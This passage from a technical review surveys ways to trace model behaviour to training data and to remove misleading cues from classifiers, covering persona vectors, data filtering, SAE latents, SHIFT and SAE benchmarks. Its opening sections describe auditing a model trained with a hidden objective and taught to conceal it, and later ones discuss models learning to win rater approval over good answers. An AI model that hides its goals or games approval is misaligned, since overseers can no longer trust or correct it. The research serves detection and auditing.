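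Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to winning. The result supports giving an investigator both, but doesn't show that the interpretability tools were worth adding for an investigator who already had semantic search. Anthropic had also used the same game while developing the agent. It took steps to avoid tailoring the agent to this one model, but warns that the success rates may still be unrepresentative.

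#### The open replication

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, using the same documents, and released it with its training data. They then tried two black-box methods: user sampling, and having the model continue a text that describes an assistant's strange behaviour and begins to explain the cause. In the original game, user sampling had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and the continuation method in 11.4%. On the new model, both methods worked before the concealment training but almost never afterwards.

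The researchers also used an SAE that someone else had trained on the ordinary Llama model, without any of the invented documents. They looked for latents that were strongly active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, added up each latent's activity over many prompts, and inspected the 20 with the highest totals. One of these became active where the model gave a country's population in brackets, recommended a film, told the user to vote or used needless decimal places. It was also active on the training documents that described the biases.

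Semantic search might well miss this link, because a film recommendation and a needless decimal place have no topic or wording in common. A latent that is active on both suggests a common cause, and running the training documents through the same SAE shows where that cause might be.

Sheshadri and colleagues, who already knew the hidden objective when they looked, are unsure whether discovering this latent would have helped an auditing team find it. In the original Llama model, the same latent responds mainly to text about chemistry and other technical subjects, though also to text about AI, so a label based on ordinary text could easily have led an auditor to dismiss it. Sheshadri and colleagues also did not compare the latent with a semantic search of the documents. The SAE that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested on the original model had no latent for the idea connecting the habits,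 so a latent like this may not always exist.

### Screening examples with persona vectors

A developer who is worried about a trait, such as sycophancy, may have no odd output to search from. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for this in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a trait, and researchers compute it by subtracting average activations on responses without the trait from those on responses with it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe two ways to score a training example that has prompt x and response y:

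vector filter = v · a(x, y)

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, a is the activation, and y′ is the response that the model already gives to x before training. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8). One example has activation (3, 4), and the model's own response has (3, 3). The vector filter gives 5, and the projection difference is 5 − 4.2 = 0.8. Another example has activation (2, 2), and the model's own response has (0, 0.5). The vector filter gives 2.8, and the projection difference is 2.8 − 0.4 = 2.4. The first example shows more of the trait, but training on the second should change the model more, because the model already responds to the first in much the same way. The disadvantage of the projection difference is that the model has to write a response to every prompt in the dataset.

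Kowal and colleagues also propose concept influence, which uses the gradient formula above but replaces the loss on one answer with the persona vector's activation. They fine-tuned models on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, removed the examples that each method ranked highest, and retrained. Concept influence worked best on all four. The two projection scores did well when the bad examples resembled the behaviour being tested, such as bad medical advice. On a dataset of faulty maths solutions, which can also make a model behave badly in general, the vector filter sometimes failed completely.

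The projections are much faster. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference 142 seconds and concept influence 1,170 seconds. But the comparison includes only white-box methods, so it doesn't show whether a developer should use any of them instead of having a language model read the data.

#### Compared with a language model that reads the data

Rosser and Lee ran that comparison in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and a model fine-tuned on the mix gave misaligned answers to 18.72% of unrelated test questions. They then used each method to choose 6,000 examples to remove before retraining. The probe is trained on activations for responses with and without the behaviour, so it is closely related to a persona vector. The activation-shift method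 compares how fine-tuning changes the activations on each example with how it changes them on prompts that bring out the behaviour.

| How the examples were chosen | Share of the bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Gradients (EK-FAC) | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation shift | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language model reading each example | 97.3% | 0.00% |

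The language model missed 163 bad examples, whereas the probe missed 1,417. This is a strong result for the black-box method, but risky financial advice is easy to recognize by reading it. The table also shows that counting planted examples can be misleading. The gradient method removed more bad examples than the activation-shift method, but its retrained model was misaligned about twice as often.

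The methods ranked differently on a fault that nobody had planted. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* studies OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. Before preference training, the model refused to write false information about a competitor. Afterwards, it still refused the plain request, but complied in 95% of attempts when the request included a formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words".

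Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as accepted and one as rejected. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, looked for the responsible pairs in three steps:

1. It found 150 harmful requests with formatting instructions that the earlier version refused and the later one answered. It subtracted the activations for the refusals from those for the harmful answers and averaged the results.
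2. For each of the 378,000 training pairs, it subtracted the activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one.
3. It ranked the pairs by how closely the direction from step 2 matched the direction from step 1.

In the pairs the probe ranked highest, the accepted response complied with a harmful prompt and the rejected one refused. When Goodfire removed the top 30,000 pairs and retrained the model, the harmful behaviour fell by 63%, more than when gradients or GPT-5-mini as a judge ranked the pairs. Both of those methods did better than the probe when Goodfire removed the fewest pairs. The probe cost about $30 to run, excluding the cost of building it, compared with $320 for the gradients and $500 for the judge.

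Goodfire's judge scored how toxic each response was. This misses the role of the formatting instruction, but a variant of the judge that also scored instruction-following did no better. The probe's main advantage over a judge is probably that nobody had to put the pattern into words, because the probe learned the direction from examples of the two versions behaving differently. Goodfire did not include keyword or embedding search in the comparison, so it is unclear whether a semantic search for harmful requests with length limits would have found the same pairs.

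*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) applied eight persona vectors to two training sets that teach the same seven false facts in different ways. Only the sycophancy vector distinguished the two sets on every fact, and the researchers don't expect the same signal from data written in another way. They also point out that screening with persona vectors can't flag a dataset whose problem isn't one of the chosen traits. A language model that scores examples against a fixed description has the same limitation, though developers can also ask it an open question.

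Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* tries to avoid choosing traits in advance. It runs a preference dataset through a model whose concepts researchers have labelled, and predicts which concepts training will strengthen or weaken. These predictions explained about 90% of the variance in what the models then learned. The method found a cluster of stories about fish dying from the smell of a character's gas, which researchers would be unlikely to think of testing for. Goodfire argues that embeddings mix every aspect of an example into one vector, and that a language model reading the data can only guess what another model will learn from it. Both arguments are plausible, but the announcement includes no head-to-head comparison to support them.

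### When no particular examples are responsible

All these methods assume that some part of the data caused the behaviour, but Rosser and Lee found that this can be wrong. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 ordinary examples and chose seven behaviours that became more common, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each method ranked highest, then retrained. On most of the behaviours, no method did clearly better than removing examples at random.

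Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples combined "valid" with a word like "feelings", but removing the top 10% of examples did not make the model use this phrasing less. Deleting every bold marker from the training data did not reduce bold text either. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, all the behaviours except refusing harmful requests still appeared to some degree. Their best guess is that the model had already learned these habits as part of a general assistant character, which almost any chat training brings out. They used a small sample of the data and a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute, so the result may not hold for a full training run.

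Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples chosen by the probe or the language model reduced it, and adding such examples to the coding problems brought it back. Goodfire's 63% reduction also concerned refusals. Its later method could restore refusals that preference training had weakened, but only partly reduced invented web links and excessive praise for nonsensical physics. So far, tracing has led to the clearest fixes in real training data when the behaviour was refusal. For a habit that affects how the model answers in general, developers should compare the examples proposed as the cause with a random set of the same size before trusting them.

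## Finding misleading patterns in a labelled dataset

Before training a classifier, or trusting one that somebody else trained, developers can search the data for patterns that separate the classes for the wrong reason, as gender separated the professors from the nurses. They can do this even if no unwanted behaviour has appeared. If they find such a pattern before training, they can fix the data and avoid training a faulty classifier. The search is difficult because two sets of texts differ in many ways, and the classifier should learn many of those differences.

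### Ranking latents by class

An SAE can propose candidates without anybody having to guess them:

1. Run every example through a model that has an SAE, and record how active each latent is, either at the last token or at its highest point in the text.
2. Compare each latent's average activity in the two classes.
3. Read the latents with the largest differences, including the texts that activate them.
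4. Check the suspicious ones against the dataset, then rewrite, remove or add examples.

Kantamneni and colleagues use this score for step 2:

d_i = | (average of a_i over class 1) − (average of a_i over class 0) |

where a_i is the activity of latent i. Suppose a question-mark latent has an activity of 4 in 60% of harmless prompts and 0 in all other prompts, so its score is 2.4. A weapons latent has an activity of 5 in 30% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones, so its score is 1.4. Both would be near the top of the list, and somebody still has to decide which of them is a mistake in the dataset. Rare cues can end up far down the list. A latent with an activity of 4 in only 5% of one class scores just 0.2.

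Smith and colleagues found a real case like this while preparing data for a probe that detects harmful requests. They took harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests to chatbots, and harmful ones from HarmBench, which is used to test chatbots. One of the latents that best separated the two sets responded to question marks. When they checked the data, they found that some Alpaca prompts were questions, but all the harmful prompts were instructions. A classifier could therefore have learned to treat questions as harmless. The researchers also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and rewrote the prompts to remove these differences.

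Smith and colleagues doubt they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand. They also think simpler methods could plausibly have worked, given more time. Counting the punctuation marks in each class would have exposed the problem in seconds, but the SAE helped because nobody had to think of doing that.

The SAE and the probe both used activations from Gemma 2, but any reader model with a question-mark latent would have worked equally well. The example is therefore weak evidence that SAEs help people understand the model being debugged.

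Goodfire's predictive data debugging comes closer to a white-box method, because it reads the data through the model that developers are about to train. As a check, Goodfire added mentions of goblins to some training responses, which made the trained model mention goblins in about half its answers. The method found the altered data, and Goodfire could then remove the effect. But a keyword search would also find goblins, so the check doesn't show that reading the data through that particular model was necessary.

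An SAE can't help find a cue that it has no latent for. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in their reader model's SAE. They suggest that this may be because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, removed many latents for harmful content. That would be a serious gap for anyone checking a dataset of toxic comments. Latents can also be narrower than their labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for living rooms that identified the English phrase almost perfectly but did not activate on its French translation.

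### Reading a probe's highest-scoring examples

Kantamneni and colleagues also describe a baseline that needs no SAE. Developers train a linear probe on the dataset, run it over a large amount of general text, and read the highest-scoring examples. If the probe has learned something irrelevant, these examples should show what it is.

The researchers tried both methods on a dataset of texts written by people and by ChatGPT. One latent separated the two with an AUC of 0.82. (AUC is the probability that a random example from one class scores higher than a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.) The latent was mainly active on full stops and other punctuation, although its automatic label was "statistical or numerical data and measurements". The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts were more likely to end in a space. The researchers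 found the same cue with the probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of general text, where most of the highest-scoring tokens were punctuation.

In three datasets of news stories, a latent labelled as mathematical or programming notation separated the classes with an AUC of about 0.99, but it was tracking text length. A developer who trusted the label would have looked for a difference in how often the texts mention numbers. Anyone using the SAE procedure needs to read the texts behind a label before acting on it.

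The other case was CoLA, a set of English sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, and where it didn't match the labels, the labels often looked wrong. For example, CoLA labels "He will can go" as grammatical. A linear probe trained on the same labels exposed similar errors, including "Rub the cloth on the baby torn". Kantamneni and colleagues then used three language models to classify 1,000 sentences, and the majority answer differed from the CoLA label for 25% of them. The true error rate may be lower, since native speakers disagreed with only 13% of labels in an earlier check.

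The SAE did help on the sentences that the vote marked as mislabelled, where the single latent was right considerably more often than the probe. This is probably because the SAE was trained without CoLA's labels and so couldn't learn their mistakes. But the latent and the probe were about equally accurate overall, so the latent must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. A developer who used the latent to choose sentences for relabelling would find more real errors but also get more false alarms.

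Kantamneni and colleagues mention two other advantages of SAEs. Labelled SAEs are already available online, which saves work. An SAE can also separate several cues, whereas a probe combines them into one score, so a strong cue may hide a weaker one.

The probe method can miss a cue if the general text doesn't contain it. For instance, if a dataset's harmful prompts all use the same chat template, ordinary web pages probably won't include the template, and the highest-scoring passages will point to something else. Running the probe over text from the same source as the dataset should help.

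An early Anthropic experiment suggests that latents can give better leads. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers on synthetic data to flag dangerous biology prompts. They noticed that a latent for academic formatting instructions counted strongly towards "harmless". It was active in 10–15% of the synthetic prompts, most of them harmless. The classifier that used latents and one that used ordinary activations had both learned this pattern from the data. When the researchers added text that activates the latent to harmful prompts, both classifiers labelled almost all of them harmless.

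Text chosen by inspecting the raw activations had much less effect, but Bricken and colleagues looked only at individual entries. Ranking texts by the probe's overall score, as Kantamneni and colleagues did later, would have been a stronger baseline. Bricken and colleagues also describe their results as preliminary.

### Preference labels and repeated phrases

The same approach works on preference data, where the label records which of two responses somebody preferred. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) subtract the text embedding of one response from that of the other and train a small SAE on the differences. The SAE has 32 latents, about four of which are active for each pair. A language model describes each latent, and a second one uses only the description to judge which response in a pair has more of the property. The researchers discard any description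 whose judgements don't correlate significantly with the latent, which helps guard against wrong descriptions. They then estimate how each property affects a response's chance of being preferred, after accounting for length.

On data from LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Many of these refusals were correct, and the winning response was often unsafe. Movva and colleagues swapped the labels on up to 1,000 pairs where the refusal latent was most active, then trained a reward model on the relabelled data. Accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no significant loss elsewhere. Random guessing would score 25% on the safety test.

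A rival method that prompts a language model to propose explanations found fewer significant preferences and missed this one. Peng and colleagues report a similar advantage on ordinary labelled text, where an SAE found more statistically significant patterns than prompting, topic models or counts of short word sequences. But Movva and colleagues note that a different prompting method had also found unsafe labels in the LMArena data. The SAE needed no access to the model being trained, since it read embeddings from a separate OpenAI model.

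Jiang and colleagues look for pairs of latents that occur together, which requires no labels at all. They score each pair by normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[ p(i, j) / (p(i)·p(j)) ] / ( −ln p(i, j) )

Here p(i) is the share of texts in which latent i is active, and p(i, j) is the share in which latents i and j are both active. The score is 0 if the two are independent and 1 if they are always active together. If each latent is active in 2% of texts and both are active in 1%, the score is ln 25 / ln 100, or about 0.70. Many high-scoring pairs are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet", so the researchers keep only pairs whose labels have dissimilar meanings.

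This method linked maths prompts to latents about hope in the responses, using 10,000 examples from the training data for Tulu 3, an open chatbot. Many responses to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct", which came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote them. A language model that processed the data in batches did not detect the link. A count of repeated phrases might have found it, but Jiang and colleagues don't report trying one.

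They then tested Tulu 3 itself on new prompts. These tests showed, as reading the dataset could not have, that the model had learned the phrase and sometimes used it on coding problems too, especially those with several parts and a named character.

### Checking whether the classifier uses the pattern

A misleading pattern is a flaw in the dataset, but it becomes a flaw in the model only if the model relies on it. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate both checks:

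1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any text.
2. The system repairs faulty code, merges duplicates, and keeps patterns that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part.
3. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same, and a second model checks the edits.
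4. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 percentage points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, the pattern counts as one that the classifier uses.

UNMASK is a black-box method because it needs only the classifier's output probabilities. The main test used MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. UNMASK reduced 625 proposed patterns to 10. BERT, a small language model trained on MNLI, used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a similar model, used six. Here are five of the ten.

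| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sentences share more than half their words | Follows | 3.18 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence contains a negation | Contradicts | 2.86 | Yes | Yes |
| The second sentence is over 1.5 times as long | Neither | 3.26 | Yes | Yes |
| The sentences contain opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradicts | 8.05 | Yes | No |
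| "Always" or "every" in the first, "never" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.01 | No | No |

The odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern predicts its label. In the last row, 83% of the pairs with the pattern are contradictions, which gives odds of 0.83 to 0.17, or about 4.9. About a third of the other pairs are contradictions, so their odds are about 0.5 and the ratio is about 10. This is the strongest association of the ten, but neither model met the test's criterion for using it. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee that a model relies on it.

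The difference between BERT and RoBERTa supports that conclusion better than the last row does. Removing the last row's pattern still lowered the probability by 7.4 points on average, a larger drop than for two of the patterns that BERT does use. The pattern probably failed only on statistical significance, and because it occurs in just 1% of contradictions, there may have been too few examples to tell. The result is unclear, so a developer shouldn't treat it as proof that the pattern is safe.

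UNMASK also can't show whether a pattern is misleading. On two sets of film reviews, it found words such as "stupid" and "superb" that were strongly associated with the labels, but none of the 13 patterns it could test counted as used by the classifier. The classifier surely relies on words like these, but the edits had to preserve each review's verdict, so they presumably replaced one unfavourable word with another. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled as toxic or not, the largest effect came from derogatory words such as "idiot". A toxicity classifier should use those words, and removing them may have made some comments less toxic.

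Ravuru and Srivastava compared UNMASK with simpler ways of finding cues by running the same repair procedure with each method's list and measuring BERT's accuracy on the CivilComments group where it was lowest. Each group pairs one of eight identities, such as Muslim or female, with one of the two labels.

| How they found the cues | Accuracy on the worst group |
| --- | --- |
| No repair | 59.0% |
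| Single words most associated with a label | 64.8% |
| Language model's proposals, unfiltered | 65.1% |
| Single words, with UNMASK's statistical filter | 68.2% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% |

The ten single words were all insults, while UNMASK's patterns covered every identity except "male" and "female", six of the eight, without using any identity labels. With a different repair procedure, the single words did better than UNMASK instead, by 69.3% to 66.0%. The table is therefore evidence for UNMASK combined with one kind of repair, not for its list of cues in general.

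Every pattern must also be expressible in a line of code, which can check for length, punctuation or shared words but usually not for a difference in topic or tone. An SAE or a probe might find more differences in topic or tone, but Ravuru and Srivastava didn't include either method in the comparison.

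## Removing a spurious cue from a classifier

Developers who discover that a classifier relies on a misleading pattern usually look for examples that don't fit it. With a few hundred biographies of male nurses and female professors, they could retrain the classifier from the opening example to ignore gender. Marks and colleagues studied a harder version of the task, in which no such examples exist but the classifier must still work on people of either gender. A classifier that uses gender and one that uses profession get the same score on the original data, so training on that data does not favor the one that uses profession.

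The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a public dataset with labels for both profession and gender. The classifier is a linear probe on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues trained the probe only on the biased set of male professors and female nurses, then scored it on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses.

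### SHIFT: a person decides what the classifier may use

Their method is called SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming:

1. Estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's answers on the biased set, and keep the latents with the largest effects. This left 67 latents from SAEs at many points in the model.
2. Have a person inspect each of these latents and judge whether it is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues rejected 55 of the 67, including some that promote female-associated words in biographies of women.
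3. Set the rejected latents to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. Optionally, train the edited classifier further on the same biased data, in case step 3 damaged something it needs.

Switching off every latent in turn would take too long, so step 1 uses gradients:

effect of removing the latent ≈ −a × (average of g at ten points between 0 and a)

Here a is how active the latent is, and g is the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to it. If a is 4 and the average gradient is −0.3, removing the latent should raise the loss by about 1.2, so the classifier depends on it. The gradient at a alone can be misleading, because if the loss has levelled off at 4, that gradient is close to zero even though removing the latent would change the loss a lot.

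These are the results on the balanced set, in percent. The middle column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, which would be 50% if it ignored gender. The last column shows its lowest accuracy across the four groups.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on biased data | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Without 55 neurons, chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
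| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Without 55 latents, chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With further training, SHIFT matches the overall accuracy of the classifier trained on balanced data and is 2.9 points behind it on the worst group. Marks and colleagues also wanted to run SHIFT on neurons, which are individual numbers inside the model, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. For the neuron row, they instead used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove. This method does much worse than SHIFT, even though SHIFT had no access to the balanced data. Choosing latents with the balanced data gives the same overall accuracy as choosing them by hand, so the human judgements were good.

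The concept bottleneck is the only other method in the table that works without balanced data. It classifies each biography solely by how closely the model's representation of it matches a list of concept vectors.

### Deleting the words instead

In 2025, other researchers tried a much simpler method that required neither an SAE nor a person to inspect 67 latents. They deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles from the biographies, then trained a linear probe on the biased set. On activations from the model's first layer, the probe reached 93.7% accuracy overall and 89.2% on the worst group, about the same as SHIFT with further training.

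The result depends on the layer. On layer 4, which SHIFT used, word deletion reached 86.5%, slightly below SHIFT without further training and well below SHIFT with it. A developer with only the biased data would have had little basis for choosing layer 1, since a probe on almost any layer can do well on that data by using gender. Even so, the task hardly requires a language model. In another test, the researchers trained probes on a different model's embeddings, the vectors for individual tokens before any layer has processed them. After word deletion, a probe trained on biased data reached 92.7%, against 89% for one trained on unbiased data with the words left in. These figures come from a single run, so the difference may be chance.

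SHIFT seems to have worked largely by deleting words. Of the 55 latents, 10 came from the SAE on the embeddings, where a latent can only represent individual tokens. Removing only those 10 gave 85.6% accuracy overall and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the result of removing all 55 without further training. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall but 58.5% on the worst group. The 84% is weak evidence that SHIFT can also remove a cue that isn't tied to particular words.

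The comparison also omits another simple baseline. A developer could give each biography to a modern language model and ask whether the person is a nurse or a professor. This requires no training data, so the developer can avoid the biased dataset. The language model might have its own gender biases, but they are probably weaker than those of a classifier trained without any examples of male nurses. SHIFT is therefore worth considering mainly when developers can't easily describe the intended label to a language model or delete the cue from the text.

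One advantage of SHIFT over word deletion is that the person inspecting the latents doesn't need to suspect gender beforehand. But a developer can also find the cue with the dataset inspection methods described above, and then delete the words.

### When no data can separate the cue from the label

Marks and colleagues had a more serious problem in mind than classifying biographies. If training rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, the model may learn either to give good answers or to win approval. Models of both kinds behave identically on tasks that people can easily check, because the answers people approve of are also the good ones. They may behave differently later, on tasks too hard for people to judge.

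The equivalent of a male nurse here would be a bad answer that people approve of, labelled as bad. Collecting such examples requires someone who can tell when the raters are wrong, and on the hardest tasks there may be no such person. Word deletion doesn't help either, because no list of words corresponds to "the rater will like this". Marks hopes that a person could look inside the model, see whether it relies on the answer's quality or on the rater's approval, and remove the wrong signal. He argues that an unintended signal is a problem because nobody meant the model to use it, however well it predicts the label, so a method for removing it shouldn't depend on finding cases where it predicts badly.

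One objection is that SHIFT did use unlabeled data that separate gender from profession. Marks and colleagues interpreted the latents by reading text from the Pile, which surely mentions some male nurses. Marks expects that the biased biographies alone would have been enough. If a latent is active only on "she" and "her", a reader can see what it responds to. From these biographies, the reader couldn't rule out that it responds to female pronouns only when they refer to nurses, but this is hardly plausible.

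That answer is convincing for this dataset. Marks accepts that ruling out rival explanations could be much harder with larger models and subtler behaviour, and the rating example involves both. A latent that responds to good answers and one that responds to answers people like might be most active on the same texts, with no cue as clear as pronouns to help a person tell them apart. Results on the biographies therefore provide very little evidence about whether SHIFT would work in the case that motivated it.

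### Methods that need no labels for the cue

Marks and colleagues say that nearly all earlier methods need labelled data that includes examples where the cue and the label disagree. Some newer methods are advertised as needing no labels for the cue, which is a weaker requirement than needing no such examples.

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such method. It assumes that the cue affects the classifier's activations more strongly than the real signal does, so an example whose cue disagrees with its label will have activations closer to those of the other class. Suppose that each activation has two numbers, the first for the cue and the second for the real signal. The cue is twice as strong as the signal and agrees with the label 90% of the time. Ordinary examples of the first class are then at (2, 1) and exceptions at (−2, 1), so the class average is (1.6, 1).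 The average of the other class is (−1.6, −1). An exception's squared distance is 12.96 from its own class average but only 4.16 from the other, so the method can pick it out without knowing what the cue is.

The method then averages the two groups with equal weight. The midpoint of (2, 1) and (−2, 1) is (0, 1), so the cue cancels out. Li and colleagues learn a simple rescaling of the activations that moves each class towards its midpoint, then retrain the classifier's last step on equal-sized samples from the two groups.

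On CivilComments, a dataset of toxic comments, Li and colleagues' method raised accuracy on the worst group from 57.1% to 79.5%. Group DRO, an older method that uses labels for the cue, reached 69.9%. On MNLI, where the cue is a negation, Li and colleagues' method raised worst-group accuracy from 68.1% to 73.1%, but Group DRO reached 77.7%.

None of this would work on the biased biographies. If every nurse is a woman, there are no exceptions to pick out and no second group to average, and the method skips any class where this happens. Methods that give extra weight to the examples a first classifier gets wrong have the same difficulty, because a classifier that uses gender makes no errors on these biographies. Li and colleagues remove the need to label the exceptions, but the data must still contain them.

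Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, get around this by creating the exceptions:

1. An image generator changes a picture until the classifier changes its answer.
2. A teacher, which can be a person or another model, looks at both pictures and decides whether the feature that matters has really changed.
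3. If it hasn't, the new picture goes into the training data with its original label.
4. The developers retrain the classifier and repeat the process.

In one experiment, researchers pasted a copyright tag onto photographs of faces so that it usually appeared with smiling. At first, the generator could change the classifier's prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling" just by changing the tag. The teacher rejected this change, and the picture became a training example in which the tag and the label disagreed. With 1,000 photographs and a correlation of 0.96 between tag and smile, accuracy averaged over the four combinations of tag and smile rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which was given perfect labels for the tag, reached only 53.0%, probably because there were so few exceptions to reweight.

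The method also worked when the cue and the label coincided perfectly, where Bender and colleagues could not apply DFR at all. This is a counterexample to the idea that only a method like SHIFT can handle such data, but it is weakened by the choice of teacher. In most of the experiments, the teacher was a model trained on data without the misleading correlation, which the developers are supposed to lack. Bender and colleagues did test a human teacher, but on simple pictures of squares with a weaker correlation of 0.6. The human's feedback improved the classifier, while random feedback reduced its accuracy to chance.

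With a human teacher, this approach, like SHIFT, depends on a person who can recognise which cues the classifier should use. But it takes much less skill to judge whether someone in a photograph is still smiling than to work out what a latent responds to. The experiments cover only images, but a language model could rewrite text for a similar purpose, as UNMASK does when it edits a pattern out of an example.

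### The spurious-correlation-removal score

SHIFT has had most of its influence as a way of scoring SAEs. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person in step 2 with an automatic choice of latents, so that the whole procedure takes seconds. They define the score as

S = (A_abl − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on balanced data, A_abl is its accuracy after the ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly to predict the intended label. A score of 1 means the ablation recovers all the accuracy lost to the cue, and 0 means it recovers none. Using the table above, SHIFT without further training has a score of (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1, or about 0.86. If an ablation also damaged the classifier's ability to classify professions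 and accuracy fell to 58%, the score would be −0.13.

The automatic version needs a way to choose latents. Karvonen and colleagues train a second probe to predict the cue, here gender, and rank each latent by

(d·w) × (average activity on women's biographies − average activity on men's)

where d is the latent's direction and w is the probe's list of weights. If d·w is 0.5 and the latent's average activity is 3 for women and 1 for men, it gets 1.0. A latent that is equally active for both gets 0, however strong it is. The procedure removes a fixed number of the highest-ranked latents.

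This choice makes the score quick to compute, but training a gender probe requires gender labels. SHIFT was meant for developers who don't have those labels and may not even know that gender is the problem. Karvonen and colleagues also tried a version in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges which latents are relevant. Its judgements agreed only moderately with a human's, but the scores with and without this filter were strongly correlated (r = 0.81). The score therefore measures how neatly an SAE separates two known concepts, not whether somebody could use the SAE to discover an unknown one.

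In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the score in a set of eight tests, which they ran on more than 200 SAEs. They calculated the score on the biographies and on Amazon reviews, where the two labels are the product category and the customer's rating. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow concepts together, scored best. With most other designs, larger dictionaries scored worse. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a larger SAE divides a concept like gender among more latents, so removing a fixed number of them removes less of the concept.

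Even a small SAE may represent gender with several latents. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that the latents of standard SAEs can't be negative, so "male" and "female" tend to become separate latents when a single latent with positive and negative values could represent both. A person using SHIFT therefore has to find and remove both latents.

#### Scores in 2026

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured the score five times on a widely used 65,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 2B. The score averaged 0.174 with 10 latents removed and 0.351 with 500. Even removing 500 latents, chosen with the help of labels for the cue, recovered only about a third of the classifier's lost accuracy. These figures aren't directly comparable with the much higher 0.86 for SHIFT, which removed latents from many SAEs throughout a smaller model, whereas the benchmark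 uses a single SAE.

Chanin also tested whether better SAEs get higher scores. He used synthetic activations built from 16,384 known directions, so he could check how well each of 35 SAEs had recovered them. Better SAEs tended to score higher with 10 latents removed (a rank correlation of 0.65) but lower with 500 removed (−0.64). Even with 10 removed, an SAE with the true directions built in scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. This is probably because such an SAE needs only one latent for the cue, so most of the other latents removed are ones the classifier needs.

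On real activations, the score sometimes fell as an SAE trained for longer. Chanin recommends not using the score at all. He estimates that if two SAEs are each measured once, their scores must differ by at least 0.031 with 10 latents removed, or 0.086 with 500, for the difference to be meaningful.

Researchers still use this score. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, add a constraint that ties each latent's encoder weights to its decoder direction. Their SAEs scored higher than standard ones on Pythia-160M, but on Gemma 2 2B they did so only when more than about 110 latents were active at a time. In November, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) included the score among its SAE tests. Given Chanin's results, a small improvement in this score is weak evidence of a better SAE and no evidence that the SAE would help anyone fix a classifier.

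#### What the score leaves out

The score ranks SAEs against one another but doesn't compare them with other ways of removing a cue. Karvonen and colleagues say in their 2024 paper that they aren't trying to improve on existing methods for erasing concepts. SAEBench adds a baseline that uses principal component analysis, an older way of splitting activations into directions, but it doesn't include word deletion or linear erasure.

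The formula would work for any method. With the same A_base and A_oracle, word deletion on layer 4 would score (86.5 − 61.9) / 31.1, or about 0.79, which is close to SHIFT's 0.86 before further training. A developer would learn more from this comparison than from a ranking of SAEs.

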